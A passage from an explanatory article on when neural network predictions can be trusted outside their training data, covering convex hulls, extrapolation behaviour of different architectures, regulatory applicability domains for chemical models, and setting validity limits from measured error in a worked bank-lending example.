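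The hull had a lower median error than the box in 11 of these 14 comparisons, and its error ranged from 42 to 103 percent of the box's. An isolation forest, which judges a point unusual if a few random splits of the data separate it from the rest, was less consistent, at 16 to 147 percent. Zhu and Burer's own method did best, at 6 to 102 percent. It takes the hull of the inputs and outputs together, so the search must choose an input whose predicted output is also consistent with the observed ones. Enlarging this hull slightly usually increased the error. A bank scoring ordinary applicants would probably see smaller differences, since nobody is searching for the network's mistakes.

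Such software can also discourage distant inputs instead of forbidding them, by adding a penalty for distance from the training data, as Schweidtmann, Bongartz and Mitsos (2022) describe in *Optimization with Trained Machine Learning Models Embedded*. The free R package *applicable* (Gotti and Kuhn, 2026) implements several of these methods.

### How often a new input falls outside the hull

The statistician Bradley Efron found a simple answer in 1965. Draw N + 1 random points and set one aside. It lies outside the hull of the other N exactly when it is a corner of the hull of all N + 1. Every point is equally likely to be the one set aside, so

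P(new point outside the hull of N points) = E(corners of the hull of N + 1 points) / (N + 1)

*The Duality of the Volumes and the Numbers of Vertices* (2021) gives this argument for points spread evenly over a convex body, and *Efron type identities for stopping sets and Poisson hulls* (2026) states the identity for independent draws from a general distribution. With a single continuous input, the hull is the range and has two corners, which gives the 2/(N + 1) from the previous section. *On the Expected Complexity of Random Convex Hulls* (2011) derives that with two inputs spread evenly over a disc, the number of corners grows roughly as the cube root of N. Eight times as much data therefore roughly doubles the number of corners and cuts the chance of falling outside the hull to about a quarter.

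The bank can use the identity without knowing the distribution. It divides the number of customers who are corners of the hull by N, just as it counted the occupations that appeared only once. In an example from *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion*, by Chatterjee, Diaconis and Holmes (2025), the hull of 100 random points in a rectangle had 15 corners. The estimated share of the rectangle outside the hull was therefore 15 percent, and the true share was 9.2 percent. They prove that the mean squared error of the estimate is at most (6d + 7)/N. For the bank, this allows a typical error of up to 29 percentage points, although the errors in their simulations in two and three dimensions were well below the limit.

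Efron's identity also explains why nearly every new point lies outside the hull when there are many inputs. Suppose there are a million points, each with 100 independent standard normal inputs. A point is a corner of the hull if it lies further out than every other point in some direction. Each point is about √100, or 10, from the centre. Along the direction from the centre through any one point, the positions of the others follow a standard normal distribution, and the highest is usually about 5. That point is therefore almost certainly a corner, and the same reasoning applies to all the others. Since nearly all the points are corners, the identity implies that a new point falls outside the hull with probability close to 1.

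The chance that a new point with d inputs falls inside the convex hull of N others is at most (N/2)·2^(−d/2). For a million points and 100 inputs, this is less than one in a billion. The training set must grow exponentially with the number of inputs for its hull to have a reasonable chance of containing a new point.

### Does learning in high dimensions always extrapolate?

In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) define interpolation as predicting inside the convex hull of the training data and extrapolation as predicting outside it. They argue that with more than about 100 dimensions, no realistic dataset is large enough for interpolation, so today's networks are always extrapolating. Since these networks often work very well, whether an input is inside the hull cannot be a good guide to accuracy. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization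 via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already observed that high-dimensional data require extrapolation even when the training and test distributions are the same.

An obvious reply is that the raw pixels of an image are the wrong place to look, because a network converts them into more useful features. Balestriero and colleagues checked this with ResNet18, an image network that had learned 512 features from the large ImageNet collection. They picked 10, 20 or 30 of the features at random and counted how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images:

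| Images | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR (small photographs) | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 90% | 26% | 1% |

Balestriero and colleagues also anticipated the reply that natural data lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Photographs of a face, for instance, might vary mainly with pose, lighting and expression. But the hull depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data, and a curved surface can spread through many dimensions. In their simulations, even when the data lay along a one-dimensional curve, the number of samples needed for new points to fall inside the hull grew exponentially as the curve wound through more dimensions.

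That answer defends their claim about the hull but makes it less important. Suppose 1,000 training points are evenly spaced around a circle. Any other point on the circle is outside the hull, because the hull's edges are straight. But it is outside by at most five millionths of the radius, and it has a training point on either side. Few people would call a prediction there worrying extrapolation.

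In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) looked for the low-dimensional surface inside networks that classify MNIST and CIFAR images. The last hidden layer had 128 units. A second network, an autoencoder, compressed their activations into a few numbers and then reconstructed them. With eight numbers, and in some cases only four, the reconstructed activations gave about the same classification accuracy as the originals. In a space with so few dimensions, nearly all test images fell inside the hull of the training images, so by this measure the networks were interpolating.

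This count is weaker evidence than it looks. The convex hull of tens of thousands of points in four dimensions usually has few corners relative to the number of points, so by Efron's identity most new points will be inside the hull regardless of what the network has learned. Reducing the data to fewer dimensions can also create the appearance of interpolation. Balestriero and colleagues took the corners of a high-dimensional cube, each of which is outside the hull of the others, and reduced them to two dimensions with eight popular methods. The resulting plots no longer showed which points were outside.

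With 16 numbers, about half of the test images were inside the hull, so Bonnasse-Gahot could compare them with those outside. An image's distance to the nearest training image reliably predicted whether the network would classify it correctly, but whether the image was inside the hull did not. Even inside the hull, the network made more errors on images far from the training data. This pattern was clearest for the more accurate networks, and it did not hold for some distance measures in a simple network that classified CIFAR images poorly.

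The two sides therefore agree that the hull is a poor guide to accuracy in high dimensions, and much of the remaining dispute is over what "interpolation" means. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) concludes that both accounts are probably right, since most predictions are close to interpolation along the surface where the data lie and extrapolation with respect to the hull. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) also emphasises distance and how densely the data cover the area, and adds that points off the flat space containing the training data are even more likely to be out-of-distribution than other points outside the hull.

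Later experiments support using the network itself to measure how similar an input is to the training data. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) compares two inputs by how small changes to each weight would alter the network's output on them. A network trained on handwritten digits recognised seven of the ten printed digits relatively well and the other three poorly, and accuracy tended to be higher where similarity to the training data was greater. *Into the danger zone* (2026) proves limits on the error of predictions well outside the data when the function being learned is very smooth and has many inputs. How far outside the data these limits hold depends on how smooth the function is. A bank would have to know that repayment follows such a smooth function before relying on this result.

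For images, it makes sense to measure distance in learned features, although a network can give an unfamiliar input almost the same features as a familiar one. The bank, with a dozen or so named inputs, can start with Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour distances and count the hull's corners to check whether the hull is still usable.

### Why the effective range differs from the data range

All of these methods describe whatever inputs they are given, so they should be given the values the network received in training, which often differ from those in the bank's file. For example, the bank's scale for credit history stops at thirty years, so even if the file contains histories of up to fifty years, the network cannot have learned any difference between thirty and fifty.

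Clipping of this kind can also hide out-of-range inputs. If the software cuts every debt share above 0.5 down to 0.5, an applicant at 0.8 gets the same score as one at 0.5 and passes any range check made afterwards, so the check has to come before the clipping.

Scaling causes a different mistake. Zhu and Burer, like many others, rescale each input to run from 0 to 1:

z = (x − min) / (max − min)

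The minimum and maximum used for scaling must come from the training data, even when the network is applied to new data. Suppose debt shares ran from 0 to 0.5 in training, so that 0.5 became 1. If the software recomputes the limits from a new batch of applicants whose shares run from 0 to 0.8, an applicant at 0.4 gets a z of 0.5, which in training meant a debt share of 0.25. Every scaled value is still between 0 and 1, but almost all of them now represent a different debt share than they did in training.

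Some developers widen the range by adding altered copies of the training examples, which is called augmentation. For example, they may rotate photographs by up to 15 degrees and keep the same labels. The effective range should include these rotations, because the network trained on them. But the added examples only justify trusting the network on such inputs if the alteration leaves the right answer unchanged. Rotating a photograph of a cat doesn't change its label, but raising a borrower's debt share by 0.1 may change how likely they are to repay.

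An input may also have no effect on the network's output. If age has none, being older than every past customer doesn't make an applicant's prediction less reliable, though a box would reject that applicant. An input that never varied in training is more dangerous. Suppose a field for foreign-currency loans was 0 for every past customer. Ordinary training changes each weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, so the weights on this field stay at their random starting values unless the developer used a method that shrinks unused weights. Those random weights then affect the score of any applicant with a 1 in that field.

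Finally, a range can contain gaps. If the bank sold one product to people with debt shares below 0.2 and another to people above 0.35, the range runs from 0 to 0.5 but has no data between 0.2 and 0.35. A histogram of each input will show such a gap. Finding gaps that exist only in combinations of inputs requires one of the joint methods above.

### What remains when the training data are unavailable

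People who buy or download a network often don't get its training data, but the files that come with it may contain information about the range of training inputs. If the software scales inputs to between 0 and 1, it must store each input's minimum and maximum, which are exactly the training ranges. For images, these may just be 0 and 255, the limits of the file format. Software that handles categories such as occupation stores a list of them. Clipping limits are usually in the code as well.

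Standardisation gives less information about the training range, because it stores only a mean and a standard deviation. By Chebyshev's inequality, at least 75 percent of the training values lie within two standard deviations of the mean and at least 89 percent within three, whatever the distribution. No value can be more than √(N − 1) standard deviations from the mean, but for 1,000 customers that limit is about 32, too loose to be much use. Many image networks also store the means and variances of their internal activations, for a step called batch normalisation. These give a rough idea of which activations were typical in training.

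Constants for separate inputs carry no information about combinations of inputs. In the example with income and spending, the stored means and standard deviations would be the same whether the correlation was 0.9 or zero, so they could not show that (2, −2) was unusual. Recovering information about combinations requires a fresh sample of inputs from the same source, if there is one, or a description of the region from the developer.

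Chemical regulators already expect such a description. Models that predict a chemical's properties, such as toxicity, from its structure are called (Q)SARs, short for (quantitative) structure-activity relationships. In November 2004, member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development agreed on five pieces of information that should accompany a model put forward for regulatory use. The third is "a defined domain of applicability" (OECD, 2004). According to the explanatory note, this is needed because the models are simplifications that make reliable predictions only for certain types of structures, properties and mechanisms. Under the European Union's chemicals law, a company may use a model's result instead of a test only if the substance falls within the domain and the result meets several other conditions, according to REACH Online's *Qualitative or Quantitative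 structure-activity relationship ((Q)SAR)*.

The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) explains how regulators should apply the principle. It leaves the method of defining the domain open but requires a definition detailed enough for an assessor to check a given substance against it. Assessors compare the substance's properties with the ranges in the training set and look for pieces of its structure that the training set lacks. A missing piece is especially important when a model predicts that a substance is harmless, because the training set may contain no example of the harm that piece causes. If a substance is clearly outside the domain, assessors should normally disregard the prediction. Near the boundary, they look more closely at other evidence of reliability. The framework's second edition applies to any modelling technique, including neural networks.

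According to the framework, developers can generally improve their performance figures by narrowing the domain. They should therefore report the domain along with the error measured inside it.

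## What the network does outside the training region

The region computed from the bank's training data shows that an applicant with a debt share of 0.8 lies outside it, but not how wrong the network's estimate for that applicant is likely to be. That error depends on how applicants with debt shares above 0.5 actually repay, which the bank's records do not show, and on how the network extrapolates beyond the data, which depends largely on its design.

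### Why the training data leave the answer open

Between −π and π, the sine of x is almost the same as this polynomial:

x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5,040 + x⁹/362,880

The sine and the polynomial differ by at most 0.007 there, but at 3π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796. Aguilar and colleagues use this pair to illustrate the underdetermination described earlier.

Their limit on how reliably a test can tell two such candidates apart, Φ(√n·ε / 2σ), has a geometric explanation. Each candidate's answers on the n training inputs are the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. If the root-mean-square gap between the candidates is ε, the two points are √n·ε apart. Noise of size σ shifts the observed answers away from the true point, with every direction equally likely. The best test picks the point closer to the observed answers, and it is wrong when the noise carries them more than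 halfway towards the other point.

With 400 examples, a gap of 0.01 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, the points are 0.2 apart. The midpoint is 0.1 from each, or half a standard deviation of the noise, so the best test is right with probability Φ(0.5), about 69 percent. Reaching 95 percent would take about 4,300 examples, or about 430,000 if the gap were 0.001.

The limit does not apply when there is no noise, because exact measurements can distinguish any two given functions that differ at a measured point. In practice, choosing between candidates can still go wrong. In 300 trials on the sine function, cross-validation selected periodic features 244 times (81.3 percent) and a polynomial of degree 7 or 9 the other 56 times.

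### Straight lines, plateaus and constants

The most common unit is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which gives a network the straight pieces and bends described earlier. The network's output continues in a straight line forever past the outermost bend.

Suppose such a network learns x² from data between −3 and 3. The slope of x² at 3 is 6, so a network that matched the curve perfectly at the edge would continue along the line 6x − 9, as Rocha and colleagues work out. At x = 6 it would give 27, while the right answer is 36. The error is (x − 3)², so it reaches 49 at x = 10. A real network usually does slightly worse, because its last linear piece cuts across the curve instead of being tangent to it. If the last bend is at x = 2.5 and the network is exact there and at x = 3, it gives 25.5 at x = 6.

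Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, showed that networks' predictions soon become close to linear outside the range of the training data. For very wide two-layer networks, they proved that the slope along any direction from the origin approaches a constant, with the difference shrinking in inverse proportion to distance. In their experiments with other widths and depths, a straight line explained more than 99 percent of the variation in predictions outside the training range. The networks therefore extrapolated squares, cosines and square roots badly but could extrapolate linear functions well.

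A network needs suitable training data to learn even a linear function. Xu and colleagues proved that, given enough examples, the network recovers the function if the training inputs extend in every direction from the origin. Errors were much larger when one input never varied or when some inputs always had the same sign. The bank's raw inputs are all positive, but subtracting the averages from the inputs and the answers would centre the data on the origin and so meet this condition.

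Sigmoid units, whose output flattens at both ends, produce plateaus instead. When Rocha and colleagues fitted x² with a sigmoid network, it levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although x² is 9 at both edges of the data. A plateau's height depends on which units remain active far outside the training region, so it can't be predicted from the training values at the edges.

Many language models use GELU units, a smooth version of ReLU. A single GELU unit grows in one direction and fades to zero in the other. Fitting x² normally takes some units that grow in each direction, and 14 of the 15 networks that Rocha and colleagues trained grew without limit on both sides instead of flattening on one. One of their networks gave about 1,100 at x = 200, where the right answer is 40,000.

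A decision tree splits the inputs into groups at thresholds and stores one answer for each group. Its output stays constant past the last threshold, so a tree that learned x² on the same interval gives at most 9 at x = 6. A random forest averages many trees, so it has the same limit.

*TabularMath* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested trees and networks on tables generated from 100 grade-school arithmetic problems. Each model was trained on the rows with the smaller answers and tested on the fifth of the rows with the largest. Four kinds of tree model gave the right whole number at most 0.2 percent of the time. TabPFN v2.5, a network pretrained to make predictions from small tables, followed the trend past the largest training answer but was exactly right only 7.8 percent of the time, compared with 39.5 percent when the test rows were a random selection. Increasing the table from 128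 to 2,048 rows raised its accuracy to 8.2 percent on the largest answers and 62.0 percent on the random selection. In 82 percent of the test cases with large answers, every main input was inside its training range, so a range check on the inputs would have passed them.

Developers can make a network level off by adding layer normalisation, a step that rescales a layer's activations to a standard size. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that a single such step keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide network within a fixed limit, however far the input is from the training data. Without layer normalisation, the output grows without limit for some training sets. The limit could stop a controller from sending an enormous voltage to a robot arm when a camera image is unusually bright. The prediction can still be wrong, and if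 the true function is a sloping straight line, levelling off causes the error.

### Confidence far from the data

Straight-line growth has an awkward consequence for networks that choose between classes. Such a network computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

probability of class k = exp(score of k) / (sum of exp(score) over all classes)

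*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that along almost any direction from the origin, a ReLU network's confidence in some class approaches 100 percent. Far enough out, every class's score changes linearly with distance, so the gap between the top score and the others keeps growing unless the highest scores have exactly the same slope. For example, suppose the score for "repays" exceeds the score for "defaults" by 0.5 + 3s, where s is the distance past the last data. The network's confidence that the applicant will repay is 62 percent at s = 0, 97 percent at s = 1 and 99.8 percent at s = 2.

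Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to correct overconfidence, only moves the overconfidence further from the training data. Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks avoid it. Their units respond only near training points, so all classes get nearly equal probabilities far from the data.

The theorem for ReLU networks assumes that inputs can grow without limit. Pixel values and the bank's debt share are bounded, so confidence on such inputs need not approach 100 percent. It can still be much too high. Hein and colleagues reduced it for images by also training the network to give every class equal probability on images of random noise.

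Later work found the same problem closer to ordinary use. In *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025), all the ReLU networks gave extreme probabilities for out-of-distribution inputs, and training on more data did not make them less certain there. A Gaussian process classifier, which relies on similarity to the training examples, gave probabilities around 50 percent. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) extends the theorem to cases where only some inputs grow, such as the time since a patient's first scan. On real and synthetic data, the limiting behaviour appeared just a few years beyond the time points the model had for a patient.

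### Outputs that drift towards a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a different pattern in networks for images and text. Across eight datasets, predictions moved closer to a single constant as inputs became less like the training data. This constant was roughly the best prediction possible without seeing the input. For a classifier, it gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training set.

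Kang and colleagues attribute this to the weights in the later layers, which respond strongly to activation patterns common in training and weakly to others. An unfamiliar input therefore produces a weaker signal as it passes through the network, until the output depends mostly on the biases, the constants each layer adds whatever the input. When they computed the output from the biases alone, it was close to the best constant answer.

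Reverting to a constant could be risky for the bank, because the constant would be the average repayment rate among past customers, whom the loan officers had picked for being good risks. If 95 percent of those customers repaid, a very unusual applicant would get a score of about 95 percent.

A developer can choose the training task so that the constant prediction leads to a safer decision. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict a reward of 1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any particular class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. A network whose predictions drift towards these averages will decline to answer.

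Hein and colleagues' theorem is compatible with Kang and colleagues' experiments because they concern different inputs. The theorem scales an input up without limit, while the experiments used rotated, noisy or differently sourced images with ordinary pixel values. Rocha and colleagues expect runaway outputs mainly from networks that predict an unrestricted number from a few inputs without normalisation, as many networks for numerical data do. The drift that Kang and colleagues observed also has exceptions, including images altered to mislead the network, and they could not say exactly when to expect it.

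*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) derives a similar drift for networks of TabPFN's kind. In the limit, the network makes the same prediction for every distant input, so it is only as accurate on them as a constant guess. The paper treats this as the end point of a trend and does not claim that any experiment reaches it.

A developer can run a given network on a series of inputs that move steadily away from a typical customer to see whether its output climbs, levels off or returns to the average. This test doesn't show which of these patterns would be right.

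### Putting known structure into the inputs

In the sine experiment described earlier, only the network that received the sine and cosine of x stayed accurate outside the training window. Every x between π and 3π has the same sine and cosine as some x in the window, so an input outside the range of x can still match the training data exactly in these features. Periodic features help only if the true function repeats. Linear regression on the same features was off by 99.8 percent on the polynomial from the start of this section, which does not repeat.

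Pretrained networks depended on the inputs in the same way. TabPFN's error outside the window fell from 226.2 percent with raw x to 0.1 percent with the periodic features, although its weights did not change. TimesFM, a network pretrained to forecast time series, had an error of only 8.9 percent without the periodic features. But it also continued data from the polynomial as if they came from a sine wave, so its pretraining had apparently biased it toward repeating patterns.

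Aguilar and colleagues then tried real measurements. By Kepler's third law, a planet's orbital period T depends on the size of its orbit, a, and the mass of its star, M. In logarithms, the law is a straight line:

log T = 1.5 log a − 0.5 log M + constant

They trained models on 1,881 planets that orbit within half the Earth's distance from the Sun, and tested them on 481 planets with larger orbits:

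| Inputs | Model | Error inside | Error outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and M | Neural network | 6.9% | 79.0% |
| log a and log M | Neural network | 4.4% | 60.9% |
| log a and log M | Linear regression | 4.2% | 3.8% |

The regression also recovered the law's exponents almost exactly, at 1.493 and −0.493. The network with logarithmic inputs failed despite having the right features, because it did not continue the straight line. The result was similar for a simulated chemical reaction. When the inputs were the products of concentrations that appear in the reaction equations, linear regression had no error outside the training region, while a neural network had an error of 16.9 percent.

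Suitable features also helped networks recognise protein-coding DNA in organisms they were not trained on. Aguilar and colleagues trained networks on yeast and tested them on five other organisms. The score was the chance of ranking a coding stretch above a non-coding one, so guessing gives 0.5. Standard networks scored between 0.45 and 0.82, and networks with features based on the genetic code scored between 0.72 and 0.96.

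In a test on detecting tumours in tissue images, the corresponding score was 0.998 for the hospitals in the training set but 0.754 for a hospital that stained its samples differently. Converting every image to a common stain, using a physical model of how dyes absorb light, raised the second score to 0.984. Standardising the colours of each image without that model raised it to 0.987, so the physical model may not have been necessary.

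Language models and other models that process sequences often receive extra numbers that mark each item's position. Aguilar and colleagues tested these position encodings on an artificial task where the right label depended only on the position within a repeating cycle. The networks trained on four cycles and had to label the next two. An encoding with the exact period built in gave average errors of at most about 0.2 percent in three network designs. The alternatives, including the standard encodings of many language models, gave errors from about 5.5 to 99 percent, compared with 99.6 percent for guessing. Some of the alternatives could have represented the right period, but the networks did not reliably learn it in training. The experiment shows that the networks needed the right period, but not how a developer could discover it.

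Partly wrong features can be hard to notice. In another periodic test, using a frequency 10 percent too low raised the error outside the training window from 0.008 to 0.258 but lowered the error inside it from 0.008 to 0.004. In a version with four interacting inputs, giving only some of them the right features was worse than leaving them all raw. Even with perfect features, the networks needed enough examples to cover the combinations of inputs, roughly 4 to the power of the number of inputs, which is about 67 million for 13 inputs.

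### The case for reliable extrapolation

Older bounds on the error outside the training region add a penalty for distance to the error inside it. If the true function and the network each change by at most L per unit of distance, the gap between them can grow by up to 2L per unit, so the penalty grows with the distance between the training and test distributions. More training data reduces only the error inside the region. If the training inputs fill a box with sides of length 1 and the test inputs fill a box with sides of length 1 + δ, the distance is proportional to δ√d, where d is the number of input variables. For the same δ, the distance is therefore ten times as large with 1,000 variables as with 10.

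*Into the danger zone*, by Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang, starts from a bound on the error outside the training region that multiplies the error inside it by a factor instead of adding a fixed penalty. If the inside error shrinks faster than this factor grows, the outside error also falls to zero as the amount of data increases.

Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang assume that the training inputs are spread evenly over a box and that the true function is holomorphic, meaning it has a convergent power series around each point, even when the inputs are complex numbers near the box. The sine and the polynomial at the start of this section are both this smooth, so smoothness alone does not determine how a function continues outside the box. They also limit the function's size over those complex inputs, which restricts how fast two functions that nearly agree inside the box can separate outside it,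 and they require the function to depend more and more smoothly on the later inputs in the list.

With m training examples, the largest error anywhere in the bigger box then falls about as fast as m^(1 − 1/p), apart from logarithmic factors. The number p is between 0 and 1, and a smaller p means faster improvement. If every side of the box grows by the same factor ω, the main condition is

(ω + √(ω² − 1))^(2/p − 1) < 1 + s

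where s is larger for smoother functions. For s = 3 and p = 0.5, ω can be up to 1.11, and the error falls about as fast as 1/m. With p = 0.8, ω can be up to 1.46, but then ten times as much data cuts the error by only about 44 percent. If the function is smooth enough in the later inputs, the sides for those inputs can grow by ever larger factors.

In experiments, ordinary neural networks learned two standard engineering formulas, one for a circuit with six inputs and one for a piston with seven. For the circuit, ten times as much data reduced the error by a factor of about 2.5 inside the training box and 1.5 in a box 30 percent wider. The piston results were similar. Polynomial models did better than the theory guarantees. For one function, it guarantees improvement only up to ω = 1.34, but more data still reduced the error at ω = 1.8.

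The same paper tests neural operators, networks that take a whole function as input and return another. One learned to predict water pressure from a map of how easily water flows through the ground. Its error on maps much rougher than those in training also fell with more data, though slowly.

Errors outside the training region can be large even when they are falling. *From Theory to Application* (2025) tested three neural operators on problems in physics and engineering. Their errors were about 13 to 34 percent on moderately unfamiliar inputs and ranged from over 50 to over 100 percent on more distant ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Neural Physics Solvers* (2026), the errors of two data-driven networks rose by orders of magnitude under new starting conditions, while the error of the paper's own solver, NOVA, rose only from 0.0029 to 0.0046.

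The theorem applies to specially constructed networks. Most of their weights can take only certain values, and their design depends on how far the test region extends. The experiments used ordinary networks without that information, and no theory yet explains why those networks did so well.

Noise is a bigger obstacle for the bank. Each loan record shows only whether a customer repaid, which is a very noisy measurement of that customer's chance of repaying. The guarantee's noise term depends on the total noise in the training answers, so if every record is about equally noisy, adding records eventually makes the guarantee worse. The theory suits simulations better because their answers are nearly exact.

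### Assumptions that extend trust, and how to check them

Trust past the last data has to rest on an assumption that the training examples alone cannot confirm. The evidence supports several, each with further requirements:

| Assumption about the truth | What else it requires | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| It consists of straight pieces | Training data that include every bend and extend in every direction | See whether the slope stays constant towards the edge |
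| It follows a known law or cycle | A model that continues the law correctly | Compare the fitted constants with the theory |
| It is a short formula | Very little noise | See whether the formula reproduces held-out answers exactly |
| It is extremely smooth | Very little noise and a limit on its size | Derive the smoothness from the equations behind the data |
| It is close to a trusted model | A proven limit on that model's error | Compare the model with measurements outside the region |

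The assumption that a short formula fits the data worked well on the arithmetic tables of Cheng and colleagues. In 72 of the 100 problems, PySR, a program that searches for such formulas, correctly answered every question whose answer was large. TabPFN did so in two. On tables made from competition mathematics problems, which involve more complicated computations, PySR was right only 15.7 percent of the time.

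*Anchor-Based Function Extrapolation with Proven Bounds and Projection Guarantees* (Hay and Sharon, 2026) shows how to correct a network outside the training region using a trusted model, called an anchor, that is provably within a distance δ of the truth there. If the network's predictions are further than δ from the anchor, the method replaces them with the closest function that is within δ of the anchor. This always reduces the network's error, and the result is never more than 2δ from the truth.

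Without a trusted model, one can sometimes calculate δ from the error inside the training region by assuming that the true function belongs to a known family. This is useful only if the family is small. If the true function and the fitted curve are both quadratics, an error of at most 0.01 between −3 and 3 can grow to 0.07 at 6. If they are polynomials of degree 9, the same error can grow to about 700.

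The bank can test an assumption by making its models extrapolate a short way into data it already has. For example, it could train on customers with debt shares up to 0.4 and test on those between 0.4 and 0.5. Aguilar and colleagues used the same method in their sine trials, testing on a strip just past the training window, and picked the periodic features every time.

The strip must be wide enough for the candidates to separate. If they differ by ε inside the training region and move apart at a rate r beyond it, a width of √3·ε/r makes their gap in the strip at least as large. With ε = 0.01 and r = 0.1 per unit of debt share, the width is 0.17, so the bank would have to hold back every customer with a debt share above about 0.33. It would also need enough customers in the strip to detect the gap despite the noise.

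A candidate that passes may still fail further out. For example, the straight-line continuation of x² past x = 3 is off by 0.01 at x = 3.1, but by 9 at x = 6.

Agreement among several networks is weaker evidence, since networks of the same design can all extrapolate in the same wrong way. Rocha and colleagues tested this on a pattern of waves whose spacing changes with distance from the centre. A model that recovered the exact rule could determine the answers to 56.3 percent of the distant test questions from the training data. Groups of ordinary networks gave confident wrong answers to those questions, which were also the most uncertain according to measures based on distance from the data.

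The comparison described earlier, of how small changes to the weights affect the output on different inputs, also provides a way to check predictions on new inputs without knowing the true outcomes. If the output on new inputs depends on combinations of weights that made no difference to any training example, the training data had no influence on those combinations. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* reports simple experiments in which such dependence accompanied failures to extrapolate. Finding no such dependence would not prove that the predictions are right.

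No known law describes how loan repayment changes beyond the training range, so the bank would do best to extend its data in small steps. It could lend to a limited number of applicants with debt shares between 0.5 and 0.55, wait for the outcomes and compare them with the network's predictions before lending at higher debt shares.

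## Setting the limit by measured error

A distance or density score can define a domain of validity once someone has measured how the network's error changes with it. To do this, the bank needs customers with known outcomes at many distances from the training data. It measures the error in each band of distances, sets the limit where the error becomes unacceptable, and then checks that limit on customers it has not used before.

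Many published boundaries are set without using the model's error. *A latent-space extrapolation grade built into graph atomic cluster expansion foundation potentials* (2026), on models of the forces between atoms, sets the boundary at the median distance among training cases plus three standard deviations. The paper separately measures how error relates to distance, so the boundary would be in the same place even if the error were unacceptable everywhere.

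The exact cut-off can matter a lot. In *QSAR-Guided Generative Framework for the Discovery of Synthetically Viable Odorants* (2025), a model rated 18,992 computer-generated molecules more than 99 percent likely to have a smell. A cut-off derived from the training data placed 93.0 percent of them inside the model's domain, while two stricter cut-offs included only 68.5 and 55.7 percent.

### Why a random test set is not enough

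Developers usually test a network on a random part of their data. This is a fair test for new cases from the training distribution, but it includes few cases far from the training data, so the average error can be low even if the network does very badly on them. *Explicit Applicability Domain Calculations* (Hosni, Gillet and Marchese Robinson, 2026) reports results for twelve data sets on the biological activity of chemical compounds. In these, 5 to 11 percent of randomly chosen test compounds were outside the model's domain, compared with 57 to 96 percent of compounds from later publications.

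The bank can get more distant test cases by holding out whole groups. Leaving out one branch at a time imitates opening a new branch, and leaving out the latest two years imitates lending to future applicants. The bank can also use a clustering algorithm to group similar customers, then leave out one group at a time. In each round, the bank trains the network on the remaining customers and records the network's error on each held-out customer and that customer's distance from the training customers. It then pools the results from all the rounds.

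In *Extrapolation validation (EV)*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) propose sorting the data by one input, training on the first 80 percent and testing on the rest. They repeat this with the order reversed, and then do the same for each of the remaining inputs. Since a test case can be extreme in one input and ordinary in the others, they also report how far the test cases lie outside the training ranges.

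On data from simple formulas that were close to linear, a tuned neural network's predictions were nearly right outside the training range. Tree-based models failed there, as in the experiments described earlier, and so did nearest-neighbour averaging.

None of these hold-outs can tell the bank about debt shares above 0.5, because it has no outcomes there.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. The bank's network predicts whether each customer will repay, and the bank tolerates wrong predictions in up to 10 percent of cases. The bank sorts 800 held-out customers into four bands by their average distance to the five nearest training customers.

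| Band | Customers | Errors | Error rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (nearest) | 400 | 16 | 4.0% | 2.5% to 6.4% |
| 2 | 300 | 18 | 6.0% | 3.8% to 9.3% |
| 3 | 80 | 11 | 13.8% | 7.9% to 23.0% |
| 4 (farthest) | 20 | 6 | 30.0% | 14.5% to 51.9% |

The intervals come from Wilson's method. If p is the observed error rate among n customers, the interval contains every true rate r that satisfies

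|p − r| ≤ 1.96 √(r(1 − r)/n)

A cautious rule is to accept a band only if its whole interval is below 10 percent. Bands 1 and 2 pass, so the limit goes at the outer edge of band 2. The true rate in band 3 could be 8 percent, which would be acceptable, but 80 customers are too few to show that it is.

The error rate across all 800 customers is 6.4 percent. A bank that looked only at this average would accept everyone, including the customers in band 4.

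Band 4 has only 20 customers, too few to measure its error rate precisely. The rate is probably too high, but it could be anywhere from about one in seven to one in two. With two fewer errors, the interval would have started at 8.1 percent, and the band would have been undecided. Even no errors would not have been enough to approve it, because if the true error rate were 10 percent, there would still be a 12 percent chance of seeing none among 20 customers. It takes 29 customers to bring that chance below 5 percent.

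Band 2's pass is also less certain than it seems. Each of the four intervals has about a 5 percent chance of missing the true rate. If the bank widens them so that the chance of at least one missing is about 5 percent, the upper end for band 2 rises to 10.4 percent.

The bank should therefore settle on a limit before testing it on fresh customers. If the true rate in band 2 is 6 percent, a new sample of 300 customers from that band would pass the original test only about two-thirds of the time, while a sample of 600 would pass about 94 percent of the time. If the bank moves the limit after seeing the new results, it needs another fresh sample.

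### Density-based domains for materials

Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, did this for models that predict the properties of materials. They estimated the density of the training data with a kernel method like the one described earlier and turned it into a score:

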